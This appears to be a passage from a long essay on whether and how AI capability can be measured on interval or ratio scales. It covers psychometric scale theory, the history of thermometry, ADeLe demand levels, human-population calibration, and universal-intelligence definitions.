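In the 1930s a British committee spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness, and never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested asking instead what kind of scale a measurement uses. Leaving aside numbers that serve only as names, he distinguished three kinds by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information:

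| Scale | Temperature example | Changes that lose nothing | Claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | A thermometer tube without numbers | Any change that keeps the order | Model B is more capable than model A |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Progress is accelerating |
| Ratio | Kelvin | Multiplying by a positive number | Model B is twice as capable as model A |

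A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C, and both are rises of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the two temperatures are 283 and 293, so the second is about 3.5% higher.

Judging whether progress is accelerating requires comparing the sizes of the gaps between models, not just their order. Suppose three models released a year apart have capability values of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the values gives 1, 4 and 9, which looks like acceleration, and taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which looks like a slowdown. All three sets of values are equally correct on an ordinal scale, because it records only the order of the models.

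Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a scale with a true zero, which Epoch AI's index lacks. The ratio of GPT-5's score to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 1.15 on the current index but was about 1.46 on the earlier version.

Stevens thought intelligence tests used ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. He still tolerated averaging the scores because it often led to useful results. Statisticians have disputed his rules about which calculations each scale permits. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticize software designers for relying on those rules. The dispute doesn't affect the example of the three models, because no statistic can recover gaps that the scale doesn't record.

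### Lewis's argument

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no current measure of AI supports claims about how fast capability is growing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Claims about the rate of progress need a scale on which equal intervals mean equal gains in capability.
2. Benchmark scores are good evidence only of which system is more capable.
3. The sizes of the gaps on a capability scale come from its makers' modelling choices.
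4. Claims about the rate of progress therefore depend on those choices.

The second premise rests on how loosely a score is connected to the ability people care about. In Lewis's example, a faster runner is, other things being equal, a better footballer, so sprint times help to rank players. But a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football, and no formula converts speed into footballing ability. A loose connection is usually enough for scores to rank ability correctly, but the gaps between scores match the gaps in ability only if the connection is almost a law.

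Epoch AI's formula illustrates the third premise. On its logistic curve, going from a score of 50% to 88% takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 98%. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the first gain would be nearly four times the second. The data hardly favour either assumption. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at both ends had R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

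Lewis considers this choice fairly minor because the long-run chart would look much the same with either curve. It would even look similar if it plotted each model's rank instead of its index value, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks are useless for measuring the speed of progress, because a company that splits one large improvement into a hundred releases moves up a hundred ranks instead of one. A measure can therefore correlate highly with the index and still get the gaps between models wrong.

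A more important assumption is that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope. If the curves' shape also changed gradually from easy benchmarks to hard ones, a steady trend on the index could hide a real acceleration or slowdown.

The measures give different sizes for the gaps between well-known models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon. Many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases had made GPT-5 seem less of a leap, and that their data on older models were sparse. Lewis thinks the scale's gaps simply reflect its assumptions.

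Conclusions about the speed of progress depend on assumptions, but the argument does not establish how strongly. A trend that appears with every plausible curve is much safer to rely on than one that appears only with the logistic curve.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Lewis's test case uses two consecutive Claude models, Opus 4.5, with a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with one of 719. The horizon grew by 426 minutes, so if capability is proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 added 145% of what all earlier work on AI had achieved. If capability is instead measured in doublings of the horizon, Opus 4.6 added about 1.3 doublings to the roughly 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5, or about a tenth to the progress since GPT-2.

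The problem doesn't depend on Opus 4.6, whose measurement was very uncertain and whose step on the 80% horizon was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. Lewis points out that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier progress, on both horizons and with narrower margins of error. Any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in each doubling than it had gained in its whole history. Multiplying the minutes by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't help, because the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same.

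The test case relies on the intuition that a version step can't outweigh the invention of language models. That intuition could be wrong, because people may compress differences in capability the way eyes and ears compress large differences in brightness and loudness. Lewis accepts this possibility but notes that it would mean a child who progresses from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics has improved by many orders of magnitude, and that a system a hundred times better than the average person could still be far below the best. These conclusions are strange but not contradictory. The case is therefore good evidence that minutes don't match the ordinary meaning of "capable", but weaker evidence that doublings do.

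### Rasch and Mokken models

Psychologists have one model that does produce real intervals. It is the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory. With θ for ability, b for difficulty and p for the chance of a right answer, the odds are:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − b)

One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question. A model with a 50% chance on one question and a 20% chance on another would rise to 73% and 40%. The unit has the same meaning for strong and weak models and for easy and hard questions. The quantity e^θ, where θ is ability, has a true zero, and doubling it doubles the odds on every question.

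A unit of ability has a single meaning only if all the questions have the same slope. If one question has a slope of 1 and another a slope of 2, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on the first and 7.4 on the second. AI benchmarks differ considerably in slope, so a Rasch index, which requires equal slopes, would have to leave many of them out.

Even a successful Rasch index would measure only the odds of answering questions correctly. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25, but nobody would conclude that the first pupil is 2.25 times as good at maths. Elo ratings in chess use nearly the same formula, but the problem is smaller there because being good at chess is largely a matter of winning. Still, Lewis notes that the best chess programs now never lose to people, so they would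 be infinitely better than people if odds fully measured chess ability.

Mokken models make much weaker assumptions than the Rasch model, so more tests satisfy them. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, gives two conditions: the chance of a right answer has to rise with ability on every question, and the curves plotting that chance against ability must not cross for different questions. However, a Mokken model can only put test-takers in order and can't show how far apart they are.

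Epoch AI's index falls between a Rasch model and a Mokken model. Its slopes can vary, so its unit lacks the constant meaning of a Rasch unit, but unlike a Mokken model, it still reports distances.

### Michell's criticism of psychological measurement

The psychologist Joel Michell made a broader criticism of his own field long before anyone built a capability index. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) distinguishes showing that an attribute is a quantity from finding out how to measure it, and argues that psychologists went straight to measuring. He later called this "pathological science", because the field accepted an untested assumption and had adopted a definition of measurement that discouraged anyone from testing it.

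Quantities can be added as well as ranked. A two-metre rod, for example, is as long as two one-metre rods laid end to end. Psychologists have theories about why one question is harder than another, but Michell knows of none that explains what would make a question require exactly twice the ability.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that the criticism applies to classical test theory but is largely irrelevant to item response theory. A related defence is that researchers test the assumption whenever they check how well an item response model fits their data. Michell answers that test makers usually discard questions that fit badly, so a good fit among the remaining questions proves little. The same objection would apply to a Rasch index for AI built by selecting benchmarks with equal slopes.

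He proposes a more direct check, which looks at whether a gain in ability can make up for an increase in difficulty. Suppose three models have these success rates:

| Model | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Middling | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Weak | 70% | 40% | 20% |

The models and questions can be ranked consistently, since stronger models do better on every kind of question and every model does worse as questions get harder. The strong model does better on medium questions than the middling model does on easy ones (80% against 75%), and the middling model does better on hard questions than the weak model does on medium ones (45% against 40%). In both cases, one step up in ability more than makes up for one step up in difficulty. If ability and difficulty were both quantities, two steps up in ability would also more than make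 up for two steps up in difficulty, so the strong model would do better on hard questions than the weak model does on easy ones, but it does worse (65% against 70%). A Mokken model fits these figures, but no Rasch model can.

This check should be easier to run on AI than on people, because testers can give a model the same questions hundreds of times. Passing it would be some evidence that capability is a quantity. But Michell considers it only second best and would want a theory that predicted the result.

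He also describes a paradox about error. If a test were so precise that everyone got every question below their level right and every question above it wrong, the results would show that one person passed ten questions and another nine, but not how far apart the two were. The Rasch model estimates that distance from the inconsistency in people's answers, so it couldn't do so if their answers were perfectly consistent. Lewis suggests in reply that a 70% success rate carries more information than a bare pass, provided the variation reflects ability and not noise. That condition is doubtful for AI models, because some of their variation comes from a randomness setting that testers can change.

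### How temperature got its scale

Measuring temperature once posed much the same problem. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how scientists solved it. Early thermometer makers marked the liquid's level at the freezing and boiling points of water, then divided the space between into equal degrees. Thermometers containing different liquids agreed at the two marks but not between them. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, scientists needed to know the true temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer. Similarly, to find out how scores rise with capability, AI researchers need to know the true capability, which they can learn only from scores.

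In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault chose between types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed by more than six degrees near 350 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340 °C, so he chose air. The test was not conclusive, since he could always have varied something else. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* says that deciding when the agreement was good enough took trained judgement.

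The theory followed within a few years. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through an ideal heat engine whose efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. His definition of 1854 made the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at one and gives out at the other:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Temperature now had a ratio scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. According to NYU, Regnault's preferred instrument was off by only about 0.4 degrees at 300 °C. Norsen (2010) argues in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* that the concept of temperature then kept its identity through two major theory changes, when physicists explained heat as the motion of particles and later redefined temperature in terms of entropy.

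This history is the best reply to Lewis and Michell, because it shows that researchers can build a good scale before they have a theory of what it measures. It also suggests that Lewis asks for too much. In 1848 Thomson had proposed a different scale, on which each degree gave the same amount of work from a given amount of heat. It agreed with the air thermometer at 0 and 100 but read about 180 where the air thermometer read 200. In modern terms, this scale is roughly the logarithm of his later one, so Thomson faced much the same choice as researchers deciding between minutes and doublings. Both scales were based on the theory of engines. He described the assumption behind the later scale as more convenient, and that scale closely matched the air thermometer. Even equal degrees of temperature therefore involve some choice, which is justified because the laws of gases and engines are simple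 on the resulting scale.

### Fixed points and a theory for AI

In thermometry, a fixed point is an event that always happens at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice. Epoch AI's index gives two models fixed values. Like the freezing and boiling marks on a thermometer, these set the zero and the size of the unit but not the spacing in between. Models with published weights would make better fixed points, because anyone could run the identical model on a new test years later. Testers would also have to keep its software and test-time compute the same.

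Researchers could apply Regnault's requirement to AI by checking whether two versions of the same measure agree on the gaps between models as well as their order. METR's two sets of tasks are a rough example. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 4.0 doublings on the original tasks and 5.9 on the revised ones. Some of this difference may be chance, but the two sets overlapped heavily, which should have brought the results closer together.

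Agreement between different kinds of measure would be stronger evidence. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, by a member of METR's staff, argues that measures that agree are probably tracking one real property, especially if they differ in design and agree over a wide range. A reader who replied to *General capability* noted that the capability index and time horizons are closely correlated. Lewis accepted this as partial evidence that some models are more capable in general, but not as evidence that the measured gaps between models are right. Two closely correlated measures can still give different dates for when progress sped up.

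Lewis mentions two candidates for the role that thermodynamics played in measuring temperature. One is the fairly regular laws that link training computation to how well a model predicts text. The other is a breakdown of work into elementary actions, whose success rates might predict success on longer tasks. How well a model predicts text seems insufficient on its own, since GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. The second candidate is closer to what Michell asks for, because it could explain why one task requires twice as much of something as another.

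The analogy with temperature fails in several ways. People design new benchmarks around the latest models, whereas ice doesn't change in response to better thermometers. Unlike temperature, capability also depends on the choice and weighting of tasks. As the METR employee points out in the post, if one model is better at Python and another at translating Latin, which one is more capable depends on how much each task counts.

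Another difference from temperature is that no single test works on every kind of AI system, and this matters most when methods change. Objects in contact settle at the same temperature, so one thermometer can measure water, iron and air, and a new material needs no new scale. A written exam, however, can't measure a program that only plays chess.

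## Ability profiles set against a human population

Researchers can give a system a profile with a separate score for each ability, so they don't have to decide how much each task should count towards a single capability score. A profile can also show that a model is strong in chemistry and weak in spatial reasoning, which an average would not show. To compare profiles over many years, researchers need scales that stay the same when they replace the questions or add new models. One proposal is to define each scale by what a task demands of any person or machine that attempts it.

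### Demand levels in ADeLe

The most developed version is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). It has 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are further reasons a question may be hard: its volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it, and its atypicality, or how unlikely it is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet.

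A rubric for each dimension describes levels from 0, where the task doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above, with three examples for each level. In spatial reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. One question can be at a high level on one dimension and a low level on another. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

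GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, assigning 289,944 levels. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then settled on joint ratings. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83, and agreement between their joint ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o therefore seems to apply the rubrics much as people do, although people could be wrong about what makes a question hard.

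To find a model's ability on a dimension, the researchers plot its success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50%. They leave out questions that have a higher level on another dimension, so that difficult calculations, for example, don't lower a model's score for knowledge of chemistry. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it has an even chance of correctly answering questions at that level and a better chance on easier ones.

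Unlike accuracy, this ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers repeated the 699 questions at level 5 many times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Unlike a value on Epoch AI's index, a model's ability also doesn't depend on other models' results.

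The method works less well for very jagged profiles. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science. It will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, because its ability in science is too low. But the question's highest requirement is in mathematics, so the failure lowers the model's mathematics score.

### Predicting success on new tasks

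If the levels capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which ones a model will get right. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. In practice, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program for each of 15 models to predict success from a question's 18 levels and how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared this approach with two others that used only the question's text. One was a language model trained for the purpose, and the other used simple numerical summaries of the words.

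AUROC measures how well a program predicts which questions the model will get right. It is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
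| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The levels help most with unfamiliar material, where users most need predictions, but they work less well for reasoning models, the newer paradigm. From new tasks to new benchmarks, the figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.85 to 0.83, while the figure for o1 fell from 0.81 to 0.71. For o1, the method therefore lost most of its advantage over the trained language model, which scored 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions, which is plausible because o1 got 84% of all the questions right.

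Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the later version in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed at new tasks. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate. The 88% is a clear improvement on that, but a smaller one than the figure alone might suggest.

### What the profiles show about tests and progress

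The levels also show what existing benchmarks require. In a 2026 technical blog, the ADeLe Team compared the dimensions that 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with those they actually measured. Dimensions that were both intended and measured made up at most 40% of the total for any benchmark, and nine benchmarks measured none of their intended dimensions. Some benchmarks tested abilities their makers hadn't mentioned, and others had too narrow a range of difficulty to measure the intended ability. This helps explain contradictory reports about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

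Profiles can show which abilities a new method improves. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models gained in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. Reasoning models also did better at understanding people's minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

Across 21 models, the best ability scores rise in nearly straight lines with release date on almost every group of dimensions. In each group, at least one model has passed level 5, which means postgraduate knowledge on the scales for academic subjects. Volume is a logarithm of human working time, so its straight line means that the length of tasks models can do has grown exponentially, as METR also found.

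The other straight lines are harder to interpret, because the step from level 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The scores of the best models are also less certain. No question has a level above 5, so any higher ability score depends on how the curve is extended beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues extended it partly by adding an artificial point at level 20, with a success rate of zero and half of the total weight. The questions are text-only, the models had no tools, and none of the 21 models is a Claude model.

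### From rubric levels to the world's population

A rubric level doesn't show how many people could do the task. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, link the two with a formula:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and the base B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If 1% of people would solve an item, it is at level 2 with base 10, because 1% is one in 10². With base 5, the same item is at level log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9. The reference group is everyone alive, which avoids baselines drawn only from students or crowd workers. But it includes babies and people with dementia, so AI may reach this "human level" more easily than the level of healthy, educated adults, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge.

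Nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world, so the researchers started from five sets of published results:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science at about ages 10 and 14
- ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests taken mostly by students, about three quarters of them in the United States in the main sample
- the UK Biobank's two-minute reasoning test for adults aged 40 to 69
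- ReliabilityBench, with 401 questions answered by 189 people in the United States and Britain

Language models then adjusted each success rate for differences in age, schooling, health and language between the people tested and the whole population. In one PISA question, for example, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. The language model received the question, this figure and a description of the pupils, and estimated what percentage of all people would succeed.

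To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, the models' errors were 12 to 16 points, while the same assumption gave an error of 12.9. Only two of the five models did better than that, and only slightly.

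The TIMSS estimates were also worse for some countries than for others. In a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was about 0.59. In another, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the models' estimates gave almost no indication of which questions were harder. Since most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries, this is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent everyone.

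A small error in the estimated share of people who can solve an item matters more when few people can solve it. If the true share is 50% and the estimate is 46%, the item's level in base 10 changes only from 0.30 to 0.34. If the true share is 1% and the estimate is 5%, the error is again four percentage points, but the level falls from 2 to 1.3.

### The fitted bases

Zhou and colleagues assumed base 10 for every dimension, so that each additional level would make success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues checked this by fitting a line relating rubric levels to the difficulty implied by the estimated success rates. If difficulty on a base-10 logarithmic scale rises by m for each rubric level, the base is 10ᵐ. For volume, m is about 1.5, so the base is about 32.

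| Dimension | Fitted base | How many times rarer success is at level 4 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 5,100 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | about 5 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2 |

Equal scores on two dimensions don't mean the same rank among people. A model that moves from level 1 to level 4 in knowledge overtakes people much faster than one that makes the same move in comprehension. Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

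If the base were exactly 1, the formula would break down, because every power of 1 is 1 and the same share of people would succeed at every level. Comprehension comes close to this. Romero and colleagues describe its base as about 1, so its levels hardly separate tasks that are easy for people from tasks that are hard. On a scale with base 1.6, an item that 1% of people can solve would need a level of 9.8, far beyond anything the rubric describes.

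Romero and colleagues suggest moving some of the upper comprehension levels down and writing harder questions for levels 4 and 5. But the problem may be the data rather than the rubric. School tests and short reasoning tests contain few very hard questions, so they provide little evidence about the upper levels. The fitted line for understanding minds, the ability with the fewest such questions, even sloped downwards, as if questions rated harder were easier.

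### The DeepMind framework

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework would compare AI systems with people directly, rather than with human scores estimated by language models. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks and calculate the percentage of people each system outperforms.

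The proposed human sample is a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. This group is narrower than the world's population, but researchers could test it. The framework's profiles are only hypothetical so far, partly because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

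Percentiles are easy to understand but can't rise above 100. Once a system outperforms everyone in a sample of 1,000, it can improve a lot without its percentile changing. A level on a logarithmic scale can keep rising, but nobody in the sample performs well enough to serve as an example of the higher levels.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the human sample. Far fewer than half of the people would themselves be above the median on all ten, and if the faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but such a system would still be much more evenly capable than a typical adult.

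### The 2025 definition of AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Ten abilities count for 10% each:

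| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

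The total is a share of the required abilities, so 57% doesn't mean GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test a human sample. They describe 100% as the score of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than a college degree.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store any new memories, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the ability scores are combined, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. The way scores are combined greatly affects the result for an uneven profile. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero, because that mean multiplies the ten scores together and GPT-5 scored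 zero for memory storage.

### Whether human abilities suit machines

Decades of research support the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as an account of human cognitive abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this research can't show whether the adapted tests measure the same property in a machine, which is again the problem of measurement invariance. Burnell and colleagues accept part of this objection to their own framework. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for AI, and that AI systems have cognitive processes people lack.

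The three projects also disagree about which human abilities to include. Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Zhou and colleagues consider processing speed and working memory not very informative about AI.

The two frameworks disagree more deeply about memory. Many AI systems look up facts with a search tool or keep a long document in their input instead of learning its contents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system together with its tools and would judge only what it can do. A system with a good search tool could therefore get a high memory score in Burnell's framework and a low one in Hendrycks's. If future AI systems store information in a new way, testers will have to decide again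 whether it counts as memory.

The ADeLe Team argues against finding AI's abilities by applying psychologists' statistical method to AI scores. The method works for people, they say, because the structure of human abilities is stable, while the population of AI models changes every few months. The method can't find an ability that every current model has, or that none has, because that ability explains none of the differences between their scores. Studies of language models have found different numbers of underlying abilities, from one to three, depending on the models and tests.

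The team therefore defines the abilities in advance and judges them by how well they predict results. It says the initial choice of list matters little as long as researchers test it this way. Accurate prediction is a good reason to use the levels, but weak evidence that the 18 abilities really exist in machines. Zhou and colleagues found that six dimensions predicted success almost as well as all of them, so quite different lists might work equally well.

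The fitted bases also raise doubt about the quantitative reasoning scale. Language models succeed less often as the required level rises, but people's estimated success falls only slightly. If both findings are right, the scale measures difficulty for machines much better than difficulty for people, and the same score means something different for each.

### Whether the calibration is circular

GPT-4o assigned ADeLe's levels and was also one of the 15 models tested, so it might have had an advantage. Its results were the easiest to predict. But they were also the easiest to predict for the two programs that used only the questions' text, so its role in setting the levels probably isn't the reason. The models' answers also provide an independent check on the levels, because meaningless levels would not have predicted success on new benchmarks.

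Romero and colleagues address another kind of circularity, using people to set a scale and then measuring people on it. They compare this to making the world's average foot a unit of length and then using it to measure feet and everything else. The comparison is fair, since any agreed unit will do, but it assumes that someone has measured the feet. Here, language models estimated the world population's results, and the estimates vary with the model. On ICAR, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the sample's results by an average of 17 percentage points, and Grok's by 34.

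The estimates may also partly reflect what is hard for language models. Romero and colleagues explain the high base for volume by saying that longer texts are a steeper barrier "for a transformer model", the kind of network behind most language models. That would explain why AI systems might fail on long tasks, but the base is supposed to describe people.

Their main reply is that researchers can check the estimates against real samples and improve them as more human data become available. This is realistic for the lower levels, where testing a few hundred people from each of many countries would correct large errors. It won't work at the top of the steepest scales. With a base of 32, level 4 corresponds to about one person in a million, so testers would need millions of participants to find even a few who succeed.

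## Definitions of intelligence that do not depend on the method

A mathematical definition of intelligence would need no human sample, even for the hardest tasks, and would apply equally to a chess program, a language model and whatever replaces them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one based on the theory of computation. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, proposed another based on how efficiently a system learns.

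### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence, roughly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

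Suppose only two environments exist, and in both the agent presses a left or a right button on each turn. In the first, the left button always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarded button alternates, starting with the left. If the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, the environments have weights of 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward when left always pays | Reward when the button alternates | Universal intelligence |
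|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.141 |
| Always alternates | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.094 |
| Learns which rule applies | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.147 |

The learner has the highest total across the two environments, even though it wastes a few turns finding out which one it is in and so is not the best in either one.

The weights need a justification, because for every environment that rewards a habit there is another that punishes it. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for a definition. The dispute matters because an agent that does well in simple environments may do badly in the ones people care about if those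 are complicated.

### Computability and the reference machine

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to know what every shorter program does. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, so a calculation can approach the true value, but no one can tell how close it is. Their practical version generates random programs in a very simple language, runs the agent in the environments those programs produce and averages the rewards. Each n-bit program has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being generated, so short programs get more weight without anyone having to calculate K.

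A more serious problem is that complexity depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language. Mathematicians can often ignore this choice because a translator of fixed length lets one language run another's programs, so the two complexities differ by at most that length. A few extra bits hardly matter for a long file, but here they appear in an exponent, so a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

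In the toy example, if the language uses 5 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second, the two agents with fixed habits swap places. The learner still scores highest, with 0.142. But if the language uses 2 bits for the first environment and 10 for the second, the agent that always presses left beats the learner, 0.250 to 0.238.

Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the full measure has the same weakness. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that repeats a single action forever, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. That machine assigns most of the weight to environments where an agent that departs from this behaviour never receives reward again. An agent that is optimal under one reference machine can score close to the minimum under another.

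Researchers could agree on one simple machine, as Legg and Veness in effect did. This makes scores comparable, but the choice of machine matters more than the choice of zero on Epoch AI's index, because a different machine could change which agent ranks higher.

### Hernández-Orallo's practical tests

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, later one of the creators of ADeLe, spent years trying to turn these ideas into usable tests. His C-test of 1998 consisted of letter series such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g. He measured the complexity of each series with a formula by Leonid Levin that adds a penalty for running time:

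Kt = program length + log₂(number of steps)

This quantity is computable because a program that runs for too long can't be the best one, so the search can stop. People did worse on series with higher values, so this purely mathematical measure captured some of what makes the puzzles hard for them.

Specialized programs can do well on static puzzles. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program that scored around the human average on several IQ tests and could do nothing else. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then designed an interactive test, published in 2010, whose environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. Testers can stop at any time, and longer sessions give more accurate results. Rewards range from −1 to +1, and the environments are balanced so that random actions earn zero on average.

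When researchers tried a simplified version of the test on 20 people and on Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm, the two did about equally well. Few people would conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. The randomly generated environments contained no language, no other people and few familiar objects, so the participants could use little of what they knew. The test treated people and the algorithm equally but apparently left out much of what "intelligence" usually means.

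### Chollet's definition

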